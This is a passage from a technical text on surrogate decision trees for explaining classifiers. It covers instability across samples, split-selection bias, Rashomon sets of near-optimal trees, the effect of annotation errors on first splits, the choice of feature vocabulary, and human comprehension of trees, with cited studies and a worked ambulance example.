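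Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, developed a test that works for trees and other kinds of surrogate. They fitted CART trees of depth three to a fixed random forest 100 times, each time with 1,000 newly generated cases. On mammogram data for breast tumours, the most common tree appeared in 44% of the runs. On measurements of cell nuclei it appeared in only 11%, probably because the best features include radius, perimeter and area, which are almost interchangeable. Letting the samples grow to as many as 100,000 cases raised these figures to 100% and 94%.

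Some of this variation is harmless. The most common mammogram tree splits first on whether the tumour has an irregular shape, and then, on both sides, on whether it has a clear margin. Another tree, found in 18% of the runs, makes these two splits in the opposite order and then splits each resulting group in the same way as the first tree, so its eight leaves contain the same groups of patients. Someone who compares only the top splits would think that the two trees group patients differently.

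The classifier can label any number of photographs, but people have to annotate each one used to fit the tree. At the pace of SECA's paid workers, 1,000 photographs would take 140 hours and a million would take 140,000. Generating synthetic rows of features doesn't help, because the classifier needs a picture to label. Detectors or vision-language models could annotate a million photographs, but they would repeat their mistakes throughout the data.

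All these tests hold the classifier fixed, which suits an audit. If the tree changes after someone retrains the classifier, the new classifier may really respond to different features.

### Features with many possible splits

CART also favours features that it can split in many ways, because each possible split is another chance to match the predictions by luck. A feature with four unordered values allows seven splits, as Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) point out in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, and one with twenty values allows 524,287.

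Strobl and colleagues simulated samples of 120 cases with one numerical feature and four others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 values. None of the features was related to the class, so each should have been chosen equally often, but CART chose those with more possible splits much more often. In a second simulation, the probability of one class was 30% for one value of the two-valued feature and 70% for the other. The impurity-based importance scores from a random forest still failed to identify this feature as relevant.

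A table with only yes/no columns avoids this problem, since every feature allows only one split. The bias returns if the table also has a colour column with fifteen values or a column for the share of the picture that a bed covers. One remedy is a conditional inference tree, which chooses the feature for each split by the p-value of a test of independence. The test accounts for the number of values, and the bias disappeared in the first simulation.

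Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) report in *The revival of the Gini importance?* that impurity-based scores from random forests also favour genetic variants whose rarer form is relatively common, and they offer a correction that takes little extra time. In a table of annotations, the equivalent bias would presumably favour features present in about half the images over rare ones.

### Many trees that fit equally well

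Even with a fixed set of images, many trees may reproduce the classifier almost equally well. Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, called this the Rashomon effect. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents TreeFARMS, a program that finds all such trees. It scores each tree by its share of errors plus a penalty λ for each leaf, and returns every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest score. CART uses the same criterion for pruning.

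Nine trees can be built from the light and the stripe alone. If λ is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, six of them belong to the set. Two of these tie for the best score, 0.155. One splits on the light first and the other on the stripe first. Both return "ambulance" if a vehicle has either feature, so they make the same 25 mistakes. CART returns the tree that starts with the light only because the light gives the larger decrease in impurity at the top node.

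The number of near-optimal trees becomes enormous with more features. For Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees within 10% of the best score. Refitting ordinary tree algorithms on different parts of the data produced only about 20,000 different trees, most of which scored outside that 10% range.

The complete set of good trees shows how much a feature's importance depends on the choice of tree. Xin and colleagues report each feature's lowest and highest importance across these trees. In a survey about coupons for bars, how often people went to bars was important in every good tree. If a feature's lowest importance is near zero, at least one good tree barely uses it. For a surrogate tree, that would be a reason to look for a proxy.

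The set is also more stable than the single best tree. Xin and colleagues prove that, after removing k of n examples, the new best tree is still in the original set if

ε ≥ 2k / (n × best score)

Removing any two of the 200 vehicles gives 4 / (200 × 0.155), or about 0.13. A list of all trees within 13% of the best tree for all 200 vehicles therefore includes the best tree for any 198 of them.

### Reporting more than one tree

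The simplest remedy for unstable splits is to draw many samples from the annotated images, fit a tree to each and report how often each feature appears in the top two or three levels. With bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement, the roof bar would come first in roughly 15% of the trees. Reporting this is more informative than showing a single tree with the light at the top. Strobl and colleagues found that drawing with replacement exaggerates chance associations, especially for features with many values, so they recommend drawing about 63% of the cases without replacement.

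These counts can make interchangeable features look weak. If CART split first on the light in half the trees and on the bar in the other half, neither would seem reliable, although every tree would start with one of them. Grouping the features solves this. In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) group features by expert judgement or correlation, and allow each split to use features from only one group. They tested this on a random forest that used 134 economic indicators to predict whether US unemployment would rise.

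| Tests allowed per split | Fidelity, expert groups | Fidelity, correlation groups | Fidelity, no groups (Trepan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 71% | 74% |
| 3 | 76% | 75% | 72% |
| 5 | 73% | 71% | 71% |

The standard deviations range from 2 to 9 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Grouping seems to reduce fidelity only slightly when a split can combine several features, but Renard and colleagues did not measure whether it makes the trees more stable. With their correlation threshold of 0.9, the flashing light and the roof bar (correlated at 0.96) would form one group, which an auditor might call "roof equipment", while the light and the red cross from the later example (0.8) would stay separate.

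An optimal tree is another option. GOSDT, the algorithm TreeFARMS builds on, searches for the tree with the best score instead of choosing one split at a time. It could find the rule "light or stripe but not both", for which CART has no first split. But it cannot determine which of two tied trees is right, and the best tree may be different with other images.

### When annotators miss the cross

None of these remedies corrects annotation errors. In the example with 1,000 photographs and 500 red crosses, missing 24% of the crosses was enough to make the tree split first on the flashing light, which the classifier ignores. The table shows how the first split depends on the share of crosses missed, assuming annotators record the lights perfectly and miss crosses equally often with and without a light.

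| Crosses missed | Decrease from the cross | Decrease from the light | First split |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.320 | cross |
| 10% | 0.409 | 0.320 | cross |
| 20% | 0.333 | 0.320 | cross |
| 25% | 0.300 | 0.320 | light |

The order changes at about 22%.

The light can mislead a reader even when the tree splits on the cross first. If annotators miss 20% of the crosses, 600 photographs have no annotated cross, and the classifier returned "ambulance" for 100 of them. A light appears in 90 of those 100 photographs and in 50 of the other 500. CART therefore splits on the light next, and the tree labels photographs with a light but no annotated cross as ambulances. This split raises the tree's agreement with the classifier from 900 to 940 photographs, because the light usually accompanies the crosses that the annotators missed. A reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the classifier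 uses both the cross and the light.

More photographs from the same annotators would make this worse, because the wrong split would appear more consistently. If they missed 25% of the crosses, nearly every tree fitted to a very large sample would split on the light first. Better annotations help. If three people each miss 25% of the crosses independently, a majority vote misses about 16%, and the tree splits on the cross first again. But if all three overlook the same small crosses, the majority vote misses them too.

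### The choice of words and pictures

Correct annotations can still produce a different tree if the features are divided differently. Suppose the annotators of the 200 vehicles had recorded blue, red and orange lights in separate columns, each marked present for 27 ambulances and 3 vans. A split on any one colour would reduce the impurity by only 0.056, compared with 0.262 for lights in general. The tree would then split first on the roof bar, which reduces the impurity by 0.247, even though the classifier and the photographs were the same.

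A coarse feature such as "vehicle part" may separate vehicles from animals better than "wheel" does, because it also covers boats and photographs in which the wheels are out of view. But it is true of every vehicle, so it can't help separate a car from a boat, while "wheel" can. The right level depends on which classes the auditor wants to tell apart. Annotating finely is safer, since a program can merge "wheel", "door" and "handlebars" into "vehicle part" later, but someone would have to look at the photographs again to divide "vehicle part".

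Auditors often use a list of features that somebody else made for another purpose. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined how much the choice of list matters by explaining one scene classifier with two annotated collections, ADE20K and Pascal, using a linear surrogate for each. With ADE20K, the top features for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. For a cornfield, the Pascal features included tyre and dog. Explanations for bedrooms were more consistent, with "bed" first in both.

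Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same problem with labels for single neurons. They labelled 123 neurons with both collections, and 60 received very different names. One neuron, for example, was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. The collections differ in their photographs as well as their labels (dogs appear in 12% of Pascal but 0.5% of ADE20K), so it is unclear which difference changed the names. They recommend choosing annotated photographs that resemble the classifier's training data. Few annotated collections are available, so an auditor may have to create one.

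They also question whether the features are simple enough to explain the classes. If a network recognises bedrooms by their beds, beds should be at least as easy for it to recognise as bedrooms. They measured this with average precision, a score for how well a model ranks pictures with a feature above pictures without it, adjusted for how common the feature is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden features and 37.5% for scenes. For the birds, it was 2.3% for features and 65.9% for species.

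The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while the features had only a linear model on top of a network trained for something else. However, using activations from a scene network instead made no significant difference. A feature that is hard to detect may still be worth keeping in the table, but a split on it should be tested before anyone relies on it.

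### How large a tree people can follow

In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 18 students and teaching assistants to use trees that classify animals and have between 3 and 10 leaves. The average difficulty rating ranged from 1.44 to 3.83 on a scale of 1 to 5, and its correlation with the number of leaves was 0.951. The depth of the part of the tree people needed affected their performance more than the total number of leaves, so a long path is harder to use than a short one in a tree of the same size. Replacing feature names with labels such as "attribute 12" also made a tree harder to understand, which supports the use of annotated features.

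Accuracy depended greatly on the task. Participants were right 98% of the time when they followed a tree to classify an animal, 92% when they had to say what would need to change for a different class, and only 62.5% when they had to find an unusual property of a class, such as egg-laying in mammals. The last task is the most like an auditor's search for an unexpected feature. Piltaver and colleagues suspect that some participants had not understood the instructions. No tree had more than ten leaves, so the study can't show how large a tree can get before people can no longer follow it.

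Ramaswamy and colleagues tested larger numbers of features, but with linear explanations. They divided 125 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers into four groups. Three of the groups looked at photographs and marked which features from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present. A program then added up the weights for four possible classes.

| Features | Present features recognised | Median time per photograph | Classifier's output predicted correctly |
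|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation gives the classifier's output when the features are marked correctly. Perfect annotation would have scored 100%, so all the errors in the last column come from people marking the wrong features. The remaining group saw example pictures for each class instead of marking features. They predicted the output correctly 60.0% of the time and took only 11.6 seconds.

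Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 features. They base this limit mainly on people's stated preferences. 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 features, and only 6% chose 64. Accuracy barely changed between 8 and 32 features. A tree also reduces the number of features a person has to check for a single photograph. A balanced tree with 32 leaves has 31 splits, but a person answers only five questions to reach a leaf. Understanding the whole classifier would still require reading all 32 paths.

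The annotators' recognition rates also matter. The workers missed 28% of the features present when they had eight to check, and 43% when they had 32. Either rate would be enough to put the flashing light above the red cross in the tree. More careful annotators should do better, but asking about a few features at a time is probably safer than giving them the whole list.

Keeping a tree small enough to read can also make it less faithful to the model it explains. In both case studies in *Approximation Trees*, one on depression and one on predicting reoffending, the trees reached their maximum depth while a statistical test still found real differences within the leaves. Larger trees would have described the forests better but been harder to reproduce and read.
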